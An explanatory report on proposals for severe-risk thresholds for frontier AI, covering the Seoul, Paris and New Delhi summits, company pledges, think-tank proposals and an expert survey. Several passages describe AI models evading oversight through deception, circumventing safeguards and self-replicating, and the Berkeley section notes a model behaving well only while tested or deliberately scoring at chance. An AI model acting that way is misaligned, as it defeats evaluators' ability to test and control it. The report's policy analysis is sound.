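# Severe-Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI from the Seoul Summit to Paris and New Delhi

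## What ministers agreed in Seoul in May 2024

In May 2024, at a summit on artificial intelligence (AI) in Seoul, ministers of 27 states and a representative of the European Union said they planned to propose thresholds at which the risks from the most advanced AI models would be severe. They aimed to have the proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. Neither the statement that governments adopted in Paris in February 2025 nor the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 contains such proposals.

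The AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted together on 21 and 22 May 2024, was the second in a series of international summits on AI. The first was the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries and the EU signed a joint declaration, according to the British minister Saqib Bhatti in the Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, which EU officials described as following from Bletchley and Seoul in the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations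 adopted the summit's non-binding declaration, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that the total had reached 91 by 24 February.

### Kinds of threshold

The Seoul texts concern "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. The frontier therefore moves as models improve. A threshold is a point set in advance beyond which a developer must add safeguards or take some other action. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish three kinds of threshold by what they measure.

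A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits like this. The researchers' own example for AI, about cybercriminals causing economic damage, uses the letters X and Y in place of figures for the amount of damage and the added probability.

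A capability threshold describes what a model can do and is usually paired with the safeguards required once a model reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, collects examples from company policies, including OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. A model crosses this threshold if it can give novices with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's policy is to hold back such a model until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk.

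A training compute threshold is set as an amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider must then evaluate the model, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. Computation is easy to count but is a poor predictor of harm, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter and base decisions mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates become more reliable.

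"Red line" is the loosest of the terms and has no agreed definition. In its stricter sense, it means a capability or behaviour that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among senior scientists, used it this way two months before Seoul. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out, for example, any AI system that could copy or improve itself unless people had explicitly approved this and helped with it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, similarly treats red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions", and distinguishes forbidden uses, such as mass surveillance of public spaces, from behaviours that developers must rule out by design.

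Others use "red line" to mean something closer to a threshold. In the UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, welcomed the Seoul company pledges and spoke of red lines where AI development would become unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". Her red line is a threshold in the sense above, because development could continue with adequate safeguards. The usage had not settled by December 2025, when 76 experts met in London for a closed session on the subject. The Future Society, which organised the session, described red lines in its account, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), as defining "the theoretical thresholds of unacceptable risks". Someone calling for red lines may therefore want an outright prohibition or much the same thing as the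 Seoul ministers.

### The wording of the ministerial statement

Governments issued three texts in Seoul, all reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration and, annexed to it, a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science. On 22 May a larger group of ministers agreed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Thresholds appear only in the ministers' text, though the leaders advocated "risk-based approaches" and looked forward to the summit in France.

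The ministers first raised thresholds in paragraph 1.2, under the heading of safety. They acknowledged a "role", alongside companies, civil society, academics and the international community, in identifying the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks "without appropriate mitigations". Under this wording, severity depends on what a model could do without adequate safeguards. If a model could teach an amateur to make a nerve agent, the risk would be severe even if its developer had installed filters that blocked every such request. A threshold of this kind marks where safeguards become necessary. The ministers did not say what any government would do when a model crossed one.

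Paragraph 1.2 also lists factors that an assessment "may include": a model's capabilities, limitations and propensities, its safeguards and how well they withstand attack, foreseeable uses and misuses, its deployment setting, and its reach. This list is the nearest thing to a method in the statement, but it includes no weights, no tests and no indication of how much of any factor would be too much.

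In paragraph 1.3 the ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. They tied this to existing law, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. The passage does not cover help to a government's weapons programme, or nuclear and radiological weapons.

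The description in paragraph 1.3 is also some way from a usable threshold. OpenAI's version specifies a type of user (a novice with basic technical training), a baseline (the tools of 2021) and a kind of weapon (a known threat). The ministers specified none of these, so two governments could have agreed on every word of the description and still disagreed about whether a given model met it.

The other named risk, in paragraph 1.4, is that a model might evade human oversight. The ministers said it could do so by circumventing safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting autonomously without explicit human approval or permission. For this risk they referred to a model's "capability or propensity", but for weapons they referred only to capability. A propensity is what a model tends to do on its own, and testing what it can do when instructed may not reveal it. The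 ministers also said it was important to gather more empirical data on highly agentic models, which can act with little supervision.

The ministers' two examples closely resemble the IDAIS list of March 2024 on weapons, deception and replication. They do not include autonomous cyberattacks, which were on the IDAIS list.

In paragraph W3 of the statement, the ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society on two tasks. They would identify the thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe if nobody took suitable steps to reduce them, and they would define which model capabilities could pose such risks. In the vocabulary of Koessler and colleagues, the plan covers both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. The statement does not use training compute as a measure of risk.

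The wording on the deadline is softer still. The ministers had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the summit in France. They could fall short of an ambition without breaking a promise, and governments could consider the proposals and then set them aside. The phrase does not specify who would consider the proposals, or whether this would happen at the Paris summit or before it. On any reading, the ministers did not undertake to adopt thresholds in Paris. Some nonetheless see a dropped commitment, while others dispute that the wording created any obligation.

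The choice of verbs looks deliberate when compared with the rest of the statement. The ministers wrote "we are committed" four times, twice about support for AI-driven innovation and access to AI resources, once about AI education, and once about advancing AI to meet challenges such as climate change and food security. In the safety paragraphs they used the verbs recognise, acknowledge, affirm and plan. Their firmest wording on safety was "we resolve", which they used about future evidence-based reports on AI risk. The first of these was to be the final version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which they expected before the French summit.

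The statement did not make anyone responsible for producing the threshold proposals. It named no lead government, working group or secretariat for this work, and set no meeting schedule or budget. The AI safety institutes, public bodies that several governments had set up to test advanced models, would have been the obvious candidates. But paragraph 1.6 gave them the tasks of sharing best practices and evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and collaborating on guidelines for safety testing. Those guidelines could have helped to set thresholds, since a threshold is of little use without a test for whether a model has crossed it, but the ministers did not link the two. They also gave France, the next host, no part in the work. The Paris summit opened less than nine months after the signing.

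In the sentence before the plan in W3, the ministers also expressed doubt about whether the science was ready. They acknowledged a need to gather more empirical data on certain risks and to turn what they already knew into "empirically grounded, proactive measures", but did not say which should come first.

### How the UK government presented it

The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, described the outcome in stronger terms than the ministers had. Its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, issued on the day the summit closed, said countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds" for frontier AI. It quoted Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, as saying that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". A summary on the government's web page for the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing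 AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024) describes the countries as agreeing "concrete steps". In the statement itself, the ministers planned to identify thresholds and develop proposals. They did not say they would set any thresholds or call them "shared".

Further down, the press release states more exactly that countries had "set the ambition of developing proposals" for discussion ahead of the French summit. The opening paragraphs alone give a different idea of what governments had taken on. Press coverage went further than the release. The headline of Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* turned thresholds into red lines, though according to the article the statement "lacked specificity". Some of the later disappointment with Paris is due to these paraphrases as much as to what the ministers signed.

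### The companies' separate pledge

A day before the ministers' statement, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary commitments by 16 companies in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks, by the summit in France.

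Under the commitments, each company's framework has to contain thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The ministers wanted to identify the point at which a risk becomes severe, whereas the companies undertook to say when a severe risk would be intolerable. Read literally, the companies' wording could allow a company to tolerate some severe risks and set its threshold higher than the ministers would have.

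On most other points the companies' text is the more demanding of the two. A company must explain how it arrived at its thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. It must check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is to one. It must also set out in advance what it will do if a model crosses a threshold, and "in the extreme" the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold. Companies can choose whether to base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place or the context of deployment, provided that someone can assess whether a model has breached them.

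The weakness is that each company sets its own threshold, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". It may also revise its approach later if it explains the change publicly. In the press release of 21 May, Yi Zeng of the Center for Long-term AI in China argued that thresholds "need to be interoperable", so that protection in one country or company extends to others. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International Scientific Report, said in the same release that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the voluntary pledge. Thresholds agreed among governments might have addressed both points by giving the companies a common standard. However, the two Seoul tracks had no formal link. The leaders' declaration noted the companies' commitments, but the ministers' statement did not mention them.

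Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the company list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, bringing the total to 20 (MLex, 2025). METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, with varying detail about thresholds.

### Who signed

Ministers from 27 states and a representative of the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on 22 May 2024. The states were France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom in Europe; Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea in Asia and the Pacific; Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda in Africa; and Canada, Chile, Mexico and the United States in the Americas. France and India, which hosted the next two summits, had therefore already agreed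 to the threshold plan. The United States was home to most of the companies that had made pledges the day before, and the United Kingdom had started the summit series.

China did not sign the ministers' statement, although its representatives attended in person and, according to the UK government, took part in the discussions on safety. One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, had accepted the separate company commitments, and two of the four companies that joined later, MiniMax and 01.ai, are also Chinese. A threshold agreed by the ministers would therefore not have bound the Chinese government, but at least some Chinese developers had promised to set their own thresholds.

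China did endorse the New Delhi declaration in 2026. So did the EU and 25 of the 27 Seoul states, all except Nigeria and Türkiye, according to the list of endorsements in the copy published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade (AI Impact Summit, 2026).

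## What civil society and academics recommended before Paris

The Seoul ministers had put nobody in charge of the work on thresholds, but several groups drew up proposals. A network of senior scientists had drawn up a list of red lines before Seoul. In the autumn of 2024, a coalition working with the French hosts asked the public and experts what the Paris summit should do. Two think tanks and a university team wrote their own recommendations, and 166 experts gave their views on possible thresholds in the *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems*.

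All of these groups wanted governments to agree on something more definite than the Seoul text. Their proposals differed mainly in how many details they left for governments to decide, such as where to set a threshold or what would happen once a model crossed it.

### From red lines to early warnings

The scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. In a joint statement, quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They pointed to the Cold War, when scientists and governments on both sides cooperated to avoid nuclear catastrophe. The statement set out five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without approval, seek power, help to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive. IDAIS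 called mainly on governments to enforce these red lines through domestic regulation and international collaboration.

On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI developer 01.ai. The organisers' account of this polite meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but China did not join the ministers' statement two months later.

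Red lines of this kind are hard to enforce on their own because they describe things that must never happen, so a regulator who waits for proof that a model has crossed one has waited too long. The scientists took up this problem at their third meeting, a three-day gathering in Venice in September 2024. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes the meeting's purpose as finding ways to enforce the Beijing list. The participants included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and governance scholars such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* calls the result the group's most substantive consensus so far, although Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, also owned the venue.

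In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (8 September 2024), scientists asked states for preparation for AI emergencies, a "Safety Assurance Framework", and independent research into verifying claims about AI safety. Under the framework, developers would have to show that their models will not cross the red lines. Authorities would use early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels below a red line, to decide which models need close scrutiny. A model might reach one, for example, by completing several of the steps needed to copy itself to another computer. Before deploying a model that exceeded the specified level, its developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe.

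The Venice design specifies what happens when a model crosses a threshold, which the Seoul ministers had left open, and puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the scientists did not set the capability levels, so a government that accepted the whole scheme would still have had to decide how many of those copying steps were too many.

The Beijing and Venice statements were also the only proposals before Paris with prominent Chinese signatories. The term "red lines" returned in 2025 with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and participants in The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report* built on that call.

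### The consultation for the Paris summit

Five organisations ran a consultation for the French summit between September and December 2024: the non-profit The Future Society, the civic-participation company Make.org, the French Digital Council, the AI and Society Institute at the École normale supérieure, and a technology policy centre at Sciences Po. According to *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, they held two open exercises, one for citizens and one for experts and organisations. The insurer AXA, the consultancy Capgemini Invent and the organisation Fathom supported the citizens' exercise.

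The citizens answered one question online: "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" The *Report of the citizen consultation* (2024) records 11,661 participants and says the organisers would pass the results to the summit's working groups. For the other exercise, The Future Society consulted more than 200 people from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents, through what it calls structured dialogue.

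The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* includes thresholds in its final list, but not prominently. It sets out five priority areas: more inclusive global governance, shared standards for safe AI, education, environmental sustainability, and AI for public purposes such as healthcare. The area on shared standards includes "clear thresholds for oversight" alongside a report card on whether companies had kept their commitments. The Future Society published no ranking of individual measures, so the consultation shows that thresholds had support, but not how that support compared with support for other measures, such as a leaderboard for energy-efficient AI.

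The more than ten thousand people who took part answered an open question about the public good, and nobody asked them whether governments should set thresholds for severe risk. The detailed request for thresholds more probably came from the 200 experts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) summarises the consultation report that The Future Society and its partners released in January 2025. According to this summary, the report called on summit participants and the network of AI safety institutes to supplement companies' voluntary pledges with concrete thresholds, and to give developers and evaluators a roadmap for applying them. The consultation therefore asked governments to produce thresholds and left others to decide what they should be.

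### Imperfect thresholds now

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that works on the governance of new technologies, did propose some content for the thresholds. In *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, a brief for the governments about to meet in Paris, Eva Behrens and Bengüsu Özcan reminded them that the Seoul signatories had already recognised a role for themselves in identifying thresholds. They also quoted Anne Bouverot, the French envoy for the summit, who wanted it to "move to concrete actions", and they thought an agreement on thresholds was the kind of action the hosts were looking for.

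They asked governments to agree that the world needs standardised thresholds for advanced AI, and each participating country to commit itself after the summit to help develop and apply them. They wanted governments to then adopt interim thresholds and update them regularly, with the summit series taking lasting responsibility for the revisions. They also asked for common definitions of terms such as "frontier AI", "evaluation" and "deception", drafted by a working group like the one behind the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Lastly, they asked countries to commit to setting up national AI regulators by the end of 2025 to apply the international guidelines and check compliance.

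For the interim thresholds, Behrens and Özcan adopted warning signs that regulators and companies already used. A model would count as potentially dangerous if it could help with biosynthesis (making biological material, including dangerous agents), replicate itself, or alter and improve its own code. They wanted governments to combine these warning signs with an upper limit on training compute. They offered two precedents for the limit without choosing between them: 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked on 20 January 2025.

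Behrens and Özcan called these "qualitative risk thresholds", but in Koessler and colleagues' terms they are capability thresholds with a compute threshold attached. The brief is also unclear about whether a model must both show a dangerous capability and exceed the compute limit, or whether either is enough. The first reading would miss small but dangerous models, and the second would flag large but harmless ones. Behrens and Özcan also attached no particular duty to crossing a threshold, which would only "signal" that a model may pose significant risks.

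They mainly argued that "reasonable, even if imperfect" thresholds would protect the public better than waiting for certainty. They accepted that AI safety is a young field and that other industries have far more experimental evidence to draw on when they set limits. But models were improving quickly, and waiting would leave a period with no standard at all. Experts could later turn the qualitative descriptions into numerical benchmarks.

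The brief cites radiology and food safety as precedents for acting on thin data, because expert bodies in both fields have set provisional limits by consensus. It links to recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection and to a 2022 publication of the European Food Safety Authority. The comparison supports the general point that regulators need not wait for complete evidence. It is weaker as a practical guide, because experts would first have to agree on what to measure for self-replication, whereas scientists can already measure radiation doses and food contaminants and experts only have to judge how much is too much.

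For their institutional requests, Behrens and Özcan drew on civil nuclear power and aviation, which CFG had already studied in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes what a national nuclear regulator should be able to do, such as grant licences and carry out inspections, and leaves each state to design its own. They wanted AI regulation to divide responsibilities the same way. Countries could also recognise one another's decisions, so that a developer whose model had passed as low-risk in one country would not have to repeat the process elsewhere.

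In their brief, Behrens and Özcan wrote that thresholds need not undermine innovation, but they did not discuss the consequences of putting a threshold in the wrong place. A threshold that is too low burdens harmless models, and one that is too high may reassure people about dangerous ones. Regular revision would limit both errors only if governments carried it out, and there was no body to do so between summits.

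The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, made a narrower request. On 26 November 2024, CNAS (2024) recommended that governments invest together in testing advanced models and align on thresholds for when a model must be tested before release. Crossing such a threshold would not by itself mean that a model was too dangerous. CNAS also cautioned that developers and outside testers used very different methods, that small changes in method could change a result, and that it was often unclear what a result meant in practice. These problems also matter for CFG's proposal, since an interim threshold for biosynthesis works only if two testers would reach the same answer about the same model.

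### The Berkeley categories and principles

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most detailed attempt to address that difficulty. Its researchers held a roundtable on 12 November 2024 and published a working paper for comment the same month. On 16 December they held an online workshop with people from universities, industry, civil society and government. The revised paper is dated February 2025 and refers to the Paris summit as still to come, but it appeared as a preprint on 4 March, three weeks after the summit closed, so delegates in Paris could have consulted only the November draft.

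The draft covered only capabilities that malicious users could exploit. After the comments, Raman and colleagues widened the scope to eight categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; model autonomy; persuasion and manipulation; deception; toxic content, including sexual images of children; discrimination; and socioeconomic disruption. They argued that focusing narrowly on catastrophic misuse neglects harms that build up gradually, such as biased decisions affecting large numbers of people.

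The wider scope adds some thresholds that are of little help in judging a model. A system crosses the socioeconomic disruption threshold if it can displace a substantial number of jobs without measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups with no means to subsist. Two countries with different welfare systems could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The toxic content threshold covers any model that complies with requests for illegal material, and according to the researchers' own evidence, people were already using models to make sexual images of children. A government that adopted all eight thresholds would have found that some existing products already crossed them.

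The general principles are more useful to someone drafting a threshold. One is to leave a margin of safety, which Raman and colleagues would do by placing the line where a model makes a "substantial" difference to an attacker, before the difference becomes severe. They urged particular caution about models whose weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) the developer intends to publish, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Another principle is to disregard built-in safeguards in at least some thresholds, since users can often get round them or remove them by further training. This principle fits the Seoul ministers' phrase "without appropriate mitigations".

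A third principle is that testers should compare a model with what an attacker could find on the internet or in textbooks, not only with rival models. If each developer had to show only that its new model was little more dangerous than the last one released, every model could pass while the total risk kept growing. Raman and colleagues also did not want to punish careful measurement, so they recommended that a small but detectable effect lead to more testing without counting as intolerable in itself.

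They insisted that companies should not set the limits alone. Regulators would decide how much harm is acceptable, and developers would then have to show that their models stay within the limit, much as the Venice scientists had proposed. To support this, they cited a survey of AI experts in which between 51 and 78 percent agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Almost 97 percent of the experts thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment when a model breached a threshold, though this does not show whether any government would order a halt.

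Raman and colleagues argued against leaving thresholds to companies partly because tolerance for risk differs between countries. Damage to infrastructure that a rich state could absorb might be catastrophic in a poorer one. By that reasoning, a single figure for all the Seoul states would be too lax for some of them, which makes an international threshold harder to agree on. Raman and colleagues offered their work as a template for companies and regulators to adapt, and several of their sample thresholds have placeholders such as "x%" instead of figures.

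### One threshold in full: help with weapons

Raman and colleagues put figures on their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first defined it in plain language, saying that a model poses an intolerable risk if it is substantially more useful than baseline sources for the information, planning and execution that malicious use would require. They then turned this definition into something testers can measure.

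The measurement comes from a "human uplift" study. Researchers ask two groups of volunteers to plan a fictitious attack, one using only the internet and the other using the internet and the model. Specialists who do not build the model then score the plans on criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and the researchers compare the groups. When Meta tested its Llama 3 model this way, experts scored each plan at four stages of an attack, on measures that included scientific accuracy, avoidance of detection and probability of success.

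A model crosses the threshold if it produces a large enough difference at any relevant stage of an attack. Raman and colleagues gave three versions of the rule, depending on how the testers express their results:

- If testers estimate the attacker's chance of success, the model crosses the threshold when it adds at least 25 percentage points.
- If testers score plans for accuracy, completeness or similar qualities, the model crosses the threshold when it adds at least 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100.
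- If testers compare volunteers with human experts, the model crosses the threshold when it closes half the gap between non-experts and experts, provided that this amounts to at least 10 points.

Suppose that plans made with the internet alone score 30 on average. Under the second rule, the model crosses the threshold if plans made with its help average 55 or more. Under the third, if experts score 70, the threshold is 50, halfway between the two scores. A model whose help raised the average to 52 would therefore cross the threshold under the third rule but not the second, so a regulator would have to choose a rule in advance.

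Developers also have to choose how to handle statistical uncertainty. A study with few volunteers might find an average uplift of 18 points, with a plausible range from 8 to 28. Raman and colleagues allowed developers to compare the threshold with either the average, which the model in this example would pass, or the top of the range, which it would fail. They added that if the range includes the threshold, testers should repeat the work with a larger sample.

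Raman and colleagues matched the figure of 25 to Anthropic's existing "Yellow Line" warning level, a 25 percent absolute increase in accuracy, rather than calculating it from expected deaths. Anthropic's "Red Line" was higher, at the point where a model enables a non-expert to perform like an expert. The Berkeley team proposed treating a model as intolerable at roughly the lower level because it wanted a margin of safety and considered Anthropic's tolerance for risk too high.

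Raman and colleagues did not start from the probability of a disaster because it is hard to estimate. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that an accidental release from a laboratory could cause a pandemic every 560 to 13,000 years, and other experts heavily contested its assumptions. Laboratories have a long record of accidents, so an estimate for AI-assisted attacks would have an even wider range. An uplift study avoids this problem, but it measures how good a plan looks to experts, not whether anyone has the materials or skills to carry it out. Raman and colleagues acknowledged that a novice's access to such knowledge might be tolerable if the chance of a successful attack were close to zero. Without reliable estimates, they preferred to err on the side of caution.

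They were less definite about what should happen when a threshold is crossed. They described intolerable risks as absolute, with no benefit that could justify them, and wrote that regulators could use strict capability thresholds for weapons to "stall model development or deployment". But they also wrote that not every threshold warrants an immediate halt, and that some should only trigger stronger risk management. They did not settle on one consequence for the 25-point threshold. In June 2025, after the summit, members of the team wrote in Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that such thresholds were among the only mechanisms by which companies might decline to release a model.

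For deception, Raman and colleagues did name a consequence. They suggested that training at larger scale should stop if a model can tell safety tests from real use 60 percent of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned with its developers' intentions. A model with this ability could behave well only while being tested. They had low confidence in the 60 percent figure, since a model capable of deception could deliberately guess at random and score 50 percent. They advised regulators to rely mainly on a broader description, under which a model is intolerable if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators.

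### The requests compared

The table lists the main requests. Its last column shows whether ministers could have put the substance of each request into a summit declaration without first agreeing on a figure, a test or a definition.

| Who asked | Whom | For what | In which form | By when | Adoptable as written? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | Governments | Enforcement of five red lines | Domestic regulation and international cooperation | No fixed date | Yes, as a statement of principle |
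| IDAIS, Venice | States | Safety cases for models above set capability levels | Safety Assurance Framework | No fixed date | In part: the scientists set no levels |
| The Future Society and partners | Summit participants and AI safety institutes | Concrete thresholds and a roadmap for applying them | Consultation report | Paris summit | In part: ministers could have ordered a roadmap, but had no thresholds to adopt |
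| CNAS | Governments | Agreement on when models need testing before release | Recommended summit outcome | Paris summit | In part: ministers could have promised to align, but had no trigger to adopt |
| CFG | Countries attending the summit | Agreement that international thresholds are necessary | Joint agreement, then a commitment by each country | Paris summit and the months after | Yes |
| CFG | Countries attending the summit | Interim thresholds for three capabilities and compute | Qualitative thresholds with regular updates | Paris summit, then revisions | In part: the brief names the capabilities but no compute figure or tests |
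| CFG | Countries attending the summit | Common definitions | Guidance document from a working group | Mandate at the Paris summit | Yes, as a mandate |
| CFG | Countries attending the summit | National AI regulators | Commitment by each country | End of 2025 | Yes, as a pledge that national law would have to carry out |
| Raman and colleagues | Developers and regulators | A limit of 25 points on uplift for weapons | Technical recommendation | No fixed date | No: governments would first have needed an agreed test, and the revised paper came out after the summit |

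## The official expert work, and whether thresholds were ready to be set

Public bodies also worked on thresholds between the Seoul and Paris summits. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises governments on policy, consulted the public and surveyed experts. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) worked with companies on their safety frameworks, and in February 2025 the two held a discussion of thresholds alongside the Paris summit. They gathered many opinions about how to design thresholds but did not propose any thresholds for ministers to consider. Many of the experts doubted that anyone could yet measure what a threshold requires, and their doubts are the best support for the view that thresholds were premature.

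### The work between the summits

The OECD opened its public consultation on 26 July 2024, two months after Seoul, and later extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October. In *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2024), the OECD secretariat wrote that consensus on the best approach was "still developing" and that some people considered the existing limits on training compute "somewhat arbitrary". It asked six open questions, including how governments or companies could set specific thresholds and what requirements should apply to systems that exceed them.

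The secretariat also wrote that 27 countries had "committed to setting risk thresholds" in Seoul, although the ministers had planned only to identify them. It intended the responses to inform further research and material for policymakers and industry. Its notice did not mention a set of proposals or the Paris summit.

AISI worked mainly on the companies' side of the Seoul agreements. In *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (19 September 2024), the UK government announced that AISI would run a conference in San Francisco in November with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. About 100 people were invited. In its call for submissions, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), AISI described the science of AI safety as "young" and asked how companies defined their thresholds, how anyone could check that these were adequate,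 and who should set them. Governments would have needed the same answers, but AISI wanted them in order to improve the companies' own frameworks.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together the testing bodies of several governments, held its first meeting in the same city on 20 and 21 November. Its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) describes six qualities of a good risk assessment, such as transparency and reproducibility. The statement mentions thresholds once, as an example of the criteria an assessor might use to estimate risk, and gives no levels. It leaves each member free to carry out assessments and weigh risks against benefits in its own way. A fact sheet on the meeting from the American standards agency NIST (2024) also lists a mission statement, more than $11 million for research on synthetic content and the findings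 of a first joint testing exercise.

On 14 November, three months before Paris, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI and an OECD official presented the OECD's preliminary survey results to its Expert Group on AI Futures. According to the OECD (2024) summary of the meeting, participants wanted more thought about when thresholds are a suitable tool. They gave speed limits as a case where a threshold might make sense, because the danger rises substantially above a certain speed. Some pointed out that deciding how much risk to tolerate is a value judgement, whereas researchers can study empirically how much risk a system poses. Others saw a large gap between what researchers can measure and what they would like to measure.

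The group's discussion of its work for 2025 focused on scenarios of how AI might develop. Member governments were still reviewing another proposal for that year, a project to identify red lines that were technically achievable and politically feasible. According to the summary, nobody suggested turning the survey results into proposals for the Paris summit.

### The expert survey

The full report, *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems*, came out on 29 August 2025, more than six months after the Paris summit. Schuett and his five co-authors had invited 379 experts, 268 from the OECD's network and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 took part, and 116 finished. Academia, government, companies and civil society each supplied roughly a fifth to a quarter of them. About 61 percent lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France,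 so the survey is weak evidence of expert opinion in most of the other countries that signed in Seoul.

Participants rated 98 statements on a five-point scale, and every question was optional. Schuett and colleagues converted the answers into scores from −2 ("strongly disagree") to +2 ("strongly agree") and reported the averages. A score of 1 corresponds to "somewhat agree".

| Statement | Average score |
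|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Governments should be able to enforce the actions that a threshold requires | 1.46 |
| Countries should set thresholds in similar ways | 1.14 |
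| Different thresholds should play different roles and use different measures | 1.13 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numerical, or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should not trigger a strict rule, because risk estimates are unreliable | 0.00 |
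| Governments and companies should set thresholds together, without a wider panel | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

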